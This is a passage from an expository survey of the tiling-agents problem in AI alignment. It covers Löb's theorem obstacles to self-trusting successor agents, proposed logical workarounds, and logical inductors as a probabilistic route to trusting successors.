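However, the agent cannot prove that κ is above 0, so as far as it can tell, a guarantee for κ steps may be worth nothing. A designer cannot fix this by adding κ > 0 to the axioms of P, because the enlarged theory would prove its own soundness for all statements that do not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. The agent also expects the guarantee to shrink with each generation, from κ steps to κ − 1 to κ − 2, although its child and grandchild use the same theory and each start again from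 κ. An outsider can see that the guarantee never runs out, but the agent cannot see this because it cannot prove that X is a winner.

The forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent must also state its goal one step at a time. "Safe for κ steps" can be stated this way, but many goals cannot. A stronger version that uses ordinals allows goals such as doing something eventually, where the agent can wait a while before choosing a deadline. Some goals are still hard to express, for reasons related to the procrastination paradox, in which every version of an agent leaves pressing a button to a later version. Fallenstein also proposed a variant called model polymorphism, which MIRI took up in its work on the theorem prover HOL, according to reviews published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

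### Successors that are no worse than the agent

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, the 2017 post that introduced the chocolate problem, avoids the obstacle by changing what X has to prove. It borrows the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where programs can cooperate with the help of Löb's theorem. Critch found such cooperation much more robust than cooperation based on a test for identical source code, because it does not depend on how the opponent is written.

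One obvious way to carry the idea over fails badly. Let X say yes to chocolate and accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts its copy, as intended. But let Y be any program, and call the quoted statement S. If PA proves S, X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, S is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. X therefore accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

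The post's solution is to count steps. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X, meaning that for every n, if X does not lose within n steps, then neither does Y. The previous argument no longer works, because if X accepts Y and does not lose within n steps, it follows only that Y does not lose within n − 1 steps, and S now requires n.

The new X accepts its own copy because no program loses in fewer steps than itself. X is also a winner. It accepts chocolate, so it does not lose in one step. PA is sound, so no program X accepts loses in one step either, and X therefore does not lose in two steps. The programs it accepts then do not lose in two steps, so X does not lose in three, and so on.

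This X accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It even accepts the proof-searching program from the previous section, which could not accept its own copy. X accepts everything that program accepts, so PA can show that the program never loses sooner than X.

Forum contributor Wei Dai proposed a variant in which X accepts a program Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. Every later member of the chain is then a program that X would have accepted directly. The drawback is that X rejects any successor that can recognise good programs X cannot. The original poster found a program that the step-counting version accepts and Wei Dai's version rejects.

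These agents prove that a successor is no worse than they are, but never that they are winners themselves, so somebody else has to establish that the first agent is good. In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* in 2012, Yudkowsky raised another objection, to solutions in which a program compares others with its own source code. In the ones he and Herreshoff had considered, the agent judged self-modification by a different rule from its other actions. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would be acting on its environment, so the rule for self-modification would not apply to the copy. This violates the fourth requirement. The step-counting solution is open to the same objection, because the chocolate problem already separates the choice of a successor from everything else the agent does.

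Yudkowsky added that a parent in such a solution knows exactly what its child will do, so the child cannot be smarter. Another commenter answered with a version of Fallenstein's game in which each new program is encrypted. Decryption takes longer each round, and the time limit grows to match. The first program therefore cannot work out what most of its successors will do, but it can still win by accepting only programs provably equivalent to itself.

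### Accepting a promise of proof

Payor's 2025 forum post, *Working through a small tiling result*, calls winners "good" programs and weakens their definition by adding the word "provably":

X is good if X says yes to chocolate and every program that X accepts is provably good.

The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about proofs, so the method that produced the sentence L in Löb's proof makes it legitimate. Let X say yes to chocolate and accept Y if its theory T proves that Y is good in this sense. To accept its copy, X has to prove that every program it accepts is provably good. This follows immediately, because X accepts a program only if it is provably good.

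X also accepts the original proof-searching program and everything that program accepts. If T is sound, a program that is good in the new sense is also a winner, because each proof in the chain can be trusted. X cannot draw this conclusion, but it no longer needs to. Payor notes that another forum member had proposed the same idea 13 years earlier.

The solution is brittle. For example, a program Z might accept Y if T proves that T proves that Y is good. Z is harmless if T is sound, but X rejects it. To accept Z, X would have to prove that whenever "Y is good" is provably provable, it is provable. If Y refuses chocolate and ψ is the statement "T proves that Y is good", X would need T to prove □ψ → ψ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove ψ, which is false. As Payor acknowledges, the agent still has no trust in its own theory. The solution works because the definition of "good" happens to require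 exactly as many layers of proof as X supplies.

By Löb's theorem, all predicates that satisfy Payor's definition are equivalent. Suppose two predicates satisfy it, and let E be the statement that they agree on every program. If T proves E, then the same programs are provably good under both predicates, so the definition makes the predicates agree. T therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. One commenter had objected that a self-referring definition usually has many solutions, so X might trust its copy but not an agent that used a different solution. The commenter later withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

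Another commenter asked whether an agent could accept a small risk at each generation, if the risks shrank fast enough for the whole chain to stay almost certainly safe. Payor replied that the agent would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. Payor also expected that whatever works with probabilities could work in logic too, once the missing pieces were found.

### Acting on what is assertible

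Weaver keeps the agent's goal and changes what counts as permission to act. The simplest change would be to let the agent act on "φ is provable" wherever it may act on φ. The agent could then rely on an assistant's report of having proved φ, but it still couldn't act if it had proved "either φ is true or φ is provable" without knowing which. Ignoring the word "provable" wherever it occurs would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that statement gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", so the agent would conclude that PA is inconsistent.

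Weaver instead adds a new predicate, "assertible", to the language of arithmetic. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some fixed system. The main axioms for the predicate are these:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when φ and ψ both are, and similarly for "or".
- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when φ(n) is assertible for every n.
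- If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both assertible, so is ψ.

Weaver deliberately includes no axiom for inferring φ from "φ is assertible". The sentence M, "M is not assertible", shows why. If M is true, the first axiom makes it assertible, which contradicts M. So M is false. If assertible sentences had to be true, M would therefore not be assertible, but that is M itself, so the system would be contradictory. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false, for sentences that mention assertibility. If the law applied to them, the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

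In exchange, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. One axiom states that the main axioms are assertible, and an induction on the lines of a proof extends this to everything they imply. Weaver then adds a rule that if φ permits an action, so does "φ is assertible". An agent that knows φ has a proof, its own or a copy's, can therefore take that action. If the agent proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable", it still cannot conclude "for every n, φ(n)", but it can conclude that this statement is assertible and act on that. If the arithmetic at the base of the system is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible.

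Handing over to a successor is harder, because the agent has to approve all the successor's future judgements in advance. One option is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver returns to constants without fixed values, one for each agent (κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on), each larger by 1 than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its goal G is then assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that G". The second agent must prove the same with κ₂ layers. Suppose the first agent knows that the second will act, and only on such a proof. Anything with a proof is assertible, which adds one layer to the second agent's κ₂. This gives the κ₁ layers the first agent needs, so it may build the second.

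No ordinary whole numbers can keep decreasing like this forever. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and suitable numbers always exist for those, so the constants introduce no contradiction. Weaver thinks every solution to the problem in its present form probably has to be nonstandard in a similar way.

### Giving up introspection or arithmetic

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for logics of knowledge and belief that lack the corresponding principle, positive introspection, under which an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ.

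Most standard logics of belief include positive introspection and the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the two clash once the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs. The agent does not believe 0 = 1, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is trivially true, and the logic requires the agent to believe it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes 0 = 1.

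Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. Instead of this principle, the first logic lets an agent believe φ only if its other beliefs are consistent with its knowing φ. The second requires only that the agent's knowledge be consistent with its knowing φ.

This solves the problem for belief but not for knowledge. Both logics keep the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know it. But this argument proves the sentence, so it is a theorem and the agent knows it after all. This contradiction, called the knower paradox, does not depend on introspection. Ahrenbach wants agents that can reason about self-referring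 sentences, so their logic of knowledge would have to give up something more. The approach is also unavailable to an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because PA satisfies the principle that corresponds to positive introspection.

Dan Willard instead gave up some arithmetic and built theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and Willard's do not assume that every two numbers have a product. They replace multiplication with operations that do not produce larger numbers, such as division. Some keep addition but can prove their consistency only for a restricted method of proof. Others can prove it for ordinary proofs, but do not assume even that every number has a next one. Despite this, they can prove suitably translated versions of everything PA proves about what never happens. A proof of consistency still gives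 an agent much less than the soundness schema would, and reasoning about how long programs run or how much memory they need usually involves multiplication.

The devices compare as follows on the four requirements:

| Device | Indefinite tiling | Coherent general belief | Trust in own program | Equal trust in an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending theories, full soundness schema | yes | no | only in the next theory | only if the copy uses the next theory |
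| Descending theories, consistency only | for goals that something never happens | no | only in the next theory, about what never happens | only if the copy uses the next theory, about what never happens |
| Parametric polymorphism | for goals stated step by step | no | with κ − 1 in place of κ | with κ − 1 in place of κ |
| Löbian cooperation | in the chocolate problem | no | only that a copy is no worse | not tested |
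| Provably good successors | in the chocolate problem | no | no | not tested |
| Assertibility | with the constants κ₁, κ₂, … | as permission to act | as permission to act | as permission to act |
| Löb-safe logics | not addressed | not addressed | no | not addressed |
| Willard's theories | not shown | not shown | consistency only | consistency only |

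## How can an agent be uncertain about facts it could compute?

Every way around Löb's theorem has a drawback for an agent that acts only on proofs. The agent could instead act on probabilities, and approve a successor Y that is 99.9 per cent likely to behave well. It would then need probabilities for statements such as "Y never opens the valve during its first 10^100 steps". Y's program, not chance, determines whether this is true, and the agent has read the program but cannot run it for that long. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a statement is true when the answer follows from what one knows but one has not worked it out.

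### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's program but not its output. This may be because the input came from a coin toss the observer did not see, or because the program computes whether a distant digit of π is odd or even and the observer has not done the calculation. The observer can learn how the coin fell only by observation, but could work out the digit by thinking for long enough.

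Probability theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss better than uncertainty about a digit of π. No computer will reach the 10^100th decimal digit of π by any known method. Someone who had to bet on its being a 7 would sensibly put the probability at about 10 per cent, but this breaks the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must also have probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1.

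An agent that obeys this rule already knows every consequence of its axioms, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience. Its probability that Y opens the valve within 10^100 steps must be either 0 or 1, but the agent can find out which only by doing the calculation it wanted to avoid. Such probabilities also can't change in response to mathematical evidence. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt inclined to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, but a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have had nothing to revise.

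The usual defence of the rules of probability has the same requirement. It is that a bettor who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who assigns its value a probability of 10 per cent, so the same reasoning would make everyone who has not worked out all of mathematics irrational.

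The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested applying the rule about implication only once somebody has proved the implication. An agent could then assign the digit a probability of 10 per cent, but it could equally assign 90 per cent, because Hacking's suggestion doesn't determine what the probability should be before the proof.

### Early proposals

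In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined probabilities directly on the sentences of a formal language. Every theorem gets probability 1, and if the theory refutes "φ and ψ", the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their separate probabilities. An assignment that follows these rules is called coherent. Gaifman also required the probability of a general statement, "for every n, ψ(n)", to be the limit, as N grows, of the probability that ψ holds for all numbers up to N. An agent that confirms more and more cases then approaches certainty about the general statement.

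In arithmetic, this last rule is far too strong. For any machine M and number t, PA either proves or refutes "M has not halted after t steps", so that statement has probability 1 or 0. By Gaifman's rule, "M never halts" has probability 1 if M runs forever and 0 if it doesn't, so a program that computed these probabilities would decide the halting problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) extends the argument to statements with any number of quantifiers. Every true statement of arithmetic then has probability 1 and every false one 0, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities.

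Marcus Hutter and three colleagues kept Gaifman's rule in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) and also wanted no statement to have probability 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can approximate the probabilities Hutter's group defined, even if it can revise its guesses forever.

Demski's 2012 proposal gives up Gaifman's rule. It builds a random theory by drawing sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, and keeping each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. A program can approximate this probability by dropping sentences as it finds contradictions, and its estimates become coherent in the limit.

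A correct limit guarantees very little, though. A program that gives every statement probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, also ends up right about every theorem. But an agent has to decide about its successor before it finds the proof, and until then the program's probability is worthless. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent probabilities that a program can approach in the limit and prove that no program can do better by their method. They then reject the result as useless for finite beings, because no one ever knows how far the current guess is from the limit, or whether it is too high or too low.

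### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

An agent that reasons about successors like itself also has to reason about its own probabilities, and this allows a new version of the liar paradox. Let P(X) be the probability the agent assigns to a sentence X. The method used to build the sentence L in Löb's proof can also build a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.3.

Suppose the system always knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(G) is below 0.3, the system is certain of this, so it is certain of G and P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the system is certain of that, so it is certain that G is false and P(G) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

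Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that a slightly weaker requirement is consistent. Their reflection principle reads:

for every φ and all fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(G) is below 0.3, the principle still makes the system certain of this, which leads to the same contradiction as before. If P(G) is above 0.3, the system is certain of that, which also leads to a contradiction. But P(G) can be exactly 0.3, because the principle applies only to values strictly inside an interval. The system is then certain that P(G) lies within any given margin of 0.3, such as between 0.29 and 0.31. It is uncertain which side of 0.3 the value falls on, and assigns a probability of 30 per cent to its being below.

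MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, since a system that can't define truth can still describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them. These probabilities are coherent, and no program can compute coherent probabilities over PA, so an agent could not use them to judge a successor.

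### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea behind the Dutch book but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. On each day n, a program publishes a new table of prices, Pₙ.

Meanwhile, a slower process proves theorems, and Dₙ is the set it has proved by day n, for instance all those with proofs in PA of at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to be sensible long before the proofs arrive.

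A trader is a program that submits orders each day. It is efficient if the time it needs to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders can depend on the prices, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling. Without this restriction, a trader could make money on the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whatever the price was, by buying at every price below 50 cents and selling at every other price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between.

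A trader does not need an opinion on whether φ is true. Suppose a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for $5. If a proof of "φ or ψ" then appears, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever settles which is true.

To value such holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contradict PA in ways that nobody has discovered by day n. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything that trader T has bought and sold up to day n, including cash. The definition is then:

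T exploits the prices if the values W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), taken over every day n and every world W consistent with Dₙ, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

The trader risks a limited sum and can still make unlimited gains. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and the trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader might lose everything spent until then, which is at most 50t cents. After that, each purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the total profit grows without limit.

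Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them. A logical inductor is a computable process whose prices satisfy it.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three parts.

The market maker sets prices against a single trader whose orders it can read in advance. It uses a rule that takes any table of prices and raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a table that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares only in sentences priced at $1 and sells shares only in sentences priced at $0.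 Neither trade can make a profit, so the trader gains nothing in any world.

For example, suppose a trader buys ten shares for every dollar the price is below 60 cents, and sells at the same rate when the price is above it. The fixed point is 60 cents, where the trader does nothing. In other cases the fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker searches through tables of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2^−n dollars. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

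Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, the budgeter scales down each day's orders so that the trader's total loss cannot exceed b dollars in any world consistent with Dₙ. It stops the trader altogether once the budget is gone, and it never alters a trader that would not have risked b dollars.

The trading firm combines all efficient traders into one. No program can identify exactly the efficient ones from their code, but the firm can list every pair of a program and a time limit of the right kind. If a program does not produce valid orders within its time limit, it makes no trade that day. Trader k joins on day k. The firm runs it with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the combined losses of all the traders cannot exceed $2.

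Each day the market maker sets prices that keep the firm's total gains below $1. Suppose that some efficient trader exploited those prices. If its budget were large enough, the budgeter would leave its trades unchanged, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains while losing at most $2 on all the other traders combined. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

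### Patterns that reach the prices before the proofs

The theorems about logical inductors follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of each statement converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. A statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price converged to 0, a trader with a single dollar could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on, and would own unlimited shares in something that might be true.

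The most useful result is that if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove.

Suppose a program takes longer on each successive input but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA cannot prove that it always does. PA can still prove it for any particular input by tracing the program's run. On day n, the proof for input n may be centuries away. Yet from some day on, a share in the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" will cost more than 99 cents on day n. Otherwise a trader could buy a share each time the price was lower, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

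The prices also reflect relations between statements. On day n, the prices of "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" for input n sum to nearly $1, even if nobody can predict the output. PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement "on every input, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", so its price never approaches $1. Gaifman's rule would require it to, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both satisfy this rule and be coherent in the limit.

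Let φₙ be the statement that the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. Assume that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out cases in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. A price near 10 cents on day 100 would be the answer about the 10^100th digit that probability theory could not give, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the price is that close by day 100.

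All the results share this weakness, because they guarantee what happens from some day on without identifying the day. One theorem shows that someone could set every price on day 23 to 0 and the process would still be a logical inductor, even though those prices would not help an agent that had to choose its successor that day.

Reasonable prices can also look wrong for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the statements in a group are true if one distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The prices of new statements tend to 50 cents, as they should. But a billion consecutive statements might be true, and anyone comparing the prices with the results so far would conclude that the prices were far too low. An agent could meet this pattern if a billion candidate successors shared one subroutine that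 the agent could not analyse.

### Consistency and halting

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor over PA can become confident in bounded versions of that claim. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 as n increases. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA can prove each of these bounded statements. The prices approach $1 even if the proofs are too long to find by day n.

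The same holds for stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to price ZFC's consistency near $1 for proofs of any such length. A process that trusted every theory until it found a contradiction would do equally well here, but a logical inductor can also recognise inconsistent theories before finding a contradiction. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the price of "theory n is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to find by then. The statement that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, has a price strictly between $0 and $1 in the limit, since PA neither proves nor refutes it.

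The results for halting are similar, and they bear directly on verifying programs. They apply when an efficient program generates a list of machines, each with an input. The machines themselves may run for any length of time.

- If every machine on the list halts, the price of "machine n halts" on day n tends to $1.
- If PA proves of each machine that it runs forever, that price tends to 0.
- If every machine runs forever but PA cannot prove it, the price of "machine n halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0, for any computable f.

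In the last case, the price of "machine n halts", with no time limit, never falls all the way to 0 for any particular machine, because no proof rules out its halting. Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody has been able to settle, is an example if it runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does. If every machine on the list is Antihydra, the price of "Antihydra halts" then stays above 0, while the price of its halting within f(n) steps goes to 0 whatever f is.

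The theorems do not contradict Turing's result, because they apply to lists in which either every machine halts or none does. If a list contains both kinds of machine, the prices will distinguish them only as well as the best efficient trader can.

An agent that judges successors can still get much of what it wanted from verification in this form. Suppose an efficient program generates candidates that never open the valve when they start on input 0. The agent may be unable to prove this of any of them. But for each n, PA can prove, by following the run, that candidate n does not open the valve within f(n) steps, so the probability the agent assigns to candidate n opening it within that time tends to 0 as n grows. If f(n) exceeds the number of steps any computer will ever take, the agent loses little by replacing "never" with "not within f(n) steps".

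The agent loses more by giving up certainty about the single case. A proof about Y applies to Y specifically, and it holds as soon as someone finds it. The theorems on prices cover a whole list of candidates and do not establish how many early ones will be mispriced. If the agent builds one of those mispriced candidates as its successor, it cannot go back and choose another.

### Programs that consult the prices

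A program built to do the opposite of what a checker predicts can consult a logical inductor too. Let `price(n, s)` run the algorithm up to day n and return the price of statement s in dollars:

```
def q(n):
    if price(n, "q(n) outputs 1") < 0.3:
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

The statement "q(n) outputs 1" is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 30 cents. It has the same form as G, but it is about prices that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n tends to 30 cents. If it were often clearly lower, a trader could buy shares sure to pay $1, and if it were often clearly higher, a trader could sell shares sure to pay nothing. So the price ends up too close to 30 cents for any efficient trader to tell whether it is above or below.

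A related theorem shows that the prices of statements about the prices themselves are accurate to within a margin that shrinks to zero. This is close to the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, but it applies to a process that a computer can run. Another theorem, about trust in later prices, matters for successors.

None of this helps a gate that has to answer yes or no. If an output of 1 means misbehaviour, a gate that accepts q(n) whenever the price of misbehaviour on day n is below 30 cents is wrong for every n. The theorem of Moser and colleagues also applies to gates built from prices. An agent that uses the price itself does better, because it can infer from a price near 30 cents that the candidate is a bad risk.

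### Running time and bounded versions

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare logical inductors with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and is uncomputable. Their algorithm is computable, but extremely slow. The market maker tries possible price tables one by one until one works. The budgeter evaluates each trader in every combination of truth values that the theorems so far allow, and 300 sentences can have up to 2^300 combinations. The paper gives no overall running time, because this depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

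Every logical inductor has a second difficulty, which faster hardware would not remove. No program can compute, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, another program could use it to decide which statements are theorems of PA, which is impossible. That program would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day after the computed one on which φ's price was below $1 by more than the margin. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If not, φ's limiting price is below $1, so the search finds such a day for some margin.

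The algorithm also gives an agent no way to focus its effort on one question, such as how Y behaves. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a reduced version on a limited subject, using a collection of very fast traders and standard optimisation methods to approximate the prices. They considered it an open empirical question whether such a system would follow logical patterns well enough to be useful.

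Recent work by Mercier and colleagues shows that coherent probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic cannot be computable. Logical inductors avoid this problem because the probabilities they assign are incoherent at every finite step and become coherent only in the limit.

Bounded proof has a similar gap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem holds for sufficiently large proof limits, and an agent with fixed memory needs to know how large. An explicit bound that grew only as a power of k and the length of P would turn Löb's argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The paper suggests starting with a table of the smallest proof limits at which two given programs cooperate.

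*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI system that only makes predictions. Statements about the ideal probability of an event, such as "it lies between 0.2 and 0.4", are either true or false given the data, but the predictor may lack the computing power to settle them. The paper assumes that, with high probability, the predictor's estimates are within some margin δ of the ideal values. If δ is 0.05 and the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35, the ideal probability very likely lies between 0.2 and 0.4. More computing power makes δ smaller. Unlike the theorems on logical inductors, this assumption gives a usable error bound at a given time, but someone has to establish δ for the questions that matter. No program can supply such a margin for a logical inductor on all theorems at once, so any bound of this kind requires restricting the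 questions.

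## Does uncertain reasoning let an agent trust its successors?

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not need a proof that its successor is good, but it still needs a reason to trust a successor whose probabilities come from the same method as its own. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not rule out such trust. Other researchers have since tried to show when this trust is justified, first for an agent's future beliefs and then for its future actions.

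### Löb's theorem with probabilities

To turn Löb's theorem into a claim about probabilities, one can replace "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 90 per cent", or use any other threshold above zero:

if a system proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", it already proves φ.

Armstrong found a counterexample. Let φ be 0 = 1, which the system can prove to be false. Suppose the system also knows that it gives theorems probabilities close to 1, and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. It can then prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.9. This makes the condition in "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1" provably false, so the system can prove the whole statement without proving 0 = 1. An agent that reasons only with proofs cannot use this argument, because it would have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

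Löb's own proof breaks down because the system can determine its probabilities only to within a margin. The sentence L is now equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ". The proof establishes only something such as "if P(L) ≥ 0.901, then φ", which is slightly weaker than L, so the system can't conclude L. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but if it were zero, Löb's argument would work.

This removes an obstacle but gives the agent no reason to trust its successor. The conditional about 0 = 1 holds only because the system never gives 0 = 1 a high probability. An agent judging a successor needs to know what happens when the successor does give a statement a high probability, such as "this action is safe", and acts on it. A system could give absurd probabilities to every question it had not settled and still provide Armstrong's counterexample. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport,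 2025) points out that Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

### Trust in later beliefs

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve desirable properties of a reasoner. One is self-trust, which means that someone thinking about a hard problem should expect their later beliefs about it to be more accurate than their present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors, computable processes that set prices on statements, to meet only two items on the list, being computable and being hard to exploit. The other ten followed, including self-trust, which is a theorem about logical inductors.

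The simplest of these results concerns expected changes of mind. Let f(n) be some day after day n. On day n, the inductor has a price for φₙ and an expectation of its price on day f(n), and the difference between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor kept expecting prices to rise, traders could profit by buying immediately and selling later.

The self-trust theorem adds a condition. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later price for φₙ will be above p, it gives φₙ a probability of at least p. To state this exactly, let Hₙ be 0 if the later price is at most p and 1 if it is clearly above p, with a smooth rise in between. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

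Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Hₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(Hₙ) − εₙ, where the error εₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

The smooth rise avoids another version of the liar paradox. Let φₙ be the statement "on day f(n), the price of this statement will be at most 50 cents". Anyone who learned that the price would be above 50 cents would know that φₙ was false, however high the price. The inductor can therefore trust its later prices only if it learns them with limited precision.

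As with other theorems on logical inductors, the error may be large on any particular day. The theorem also guarantees little about later beliefs to which the inductor assigns low probability. If Eₙ(Hₙ) is smaller than εₙ, the inequality holds whatever probability the inductor assigns to φₙ.

A long chain of successors can fail even if the chance of error at each handover tends to zero. Suppose the nth handover goes wrong with probability 1/(n + 1), independently of the others. The chance that the first 99 handovers all go well is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100, which is 1 in 100. An endless chain is likely to succeed only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small, and the self-trust theorem doesn't establish how fast they shrink.

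The theorem also covers only what the same inductor will believe on a later day. A successor may run a different program, and it will act on its beliefs.

### Trust in later actions

Sam Eisenstat extended the result to actions in a theorem published in 2018. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each day, and a known rule gives the utility of every infinite sequence of choices. Each day a logical inductor estimates the utility of choosing 0 and of choosing 1, assuming the agent then continues as itself, and the agent takes the option with the higher estimate. A single choice eventually has almost no effect on the total utility, so Eisenstat rescales the utility each day to keep the difference between the options from becoming negligible.

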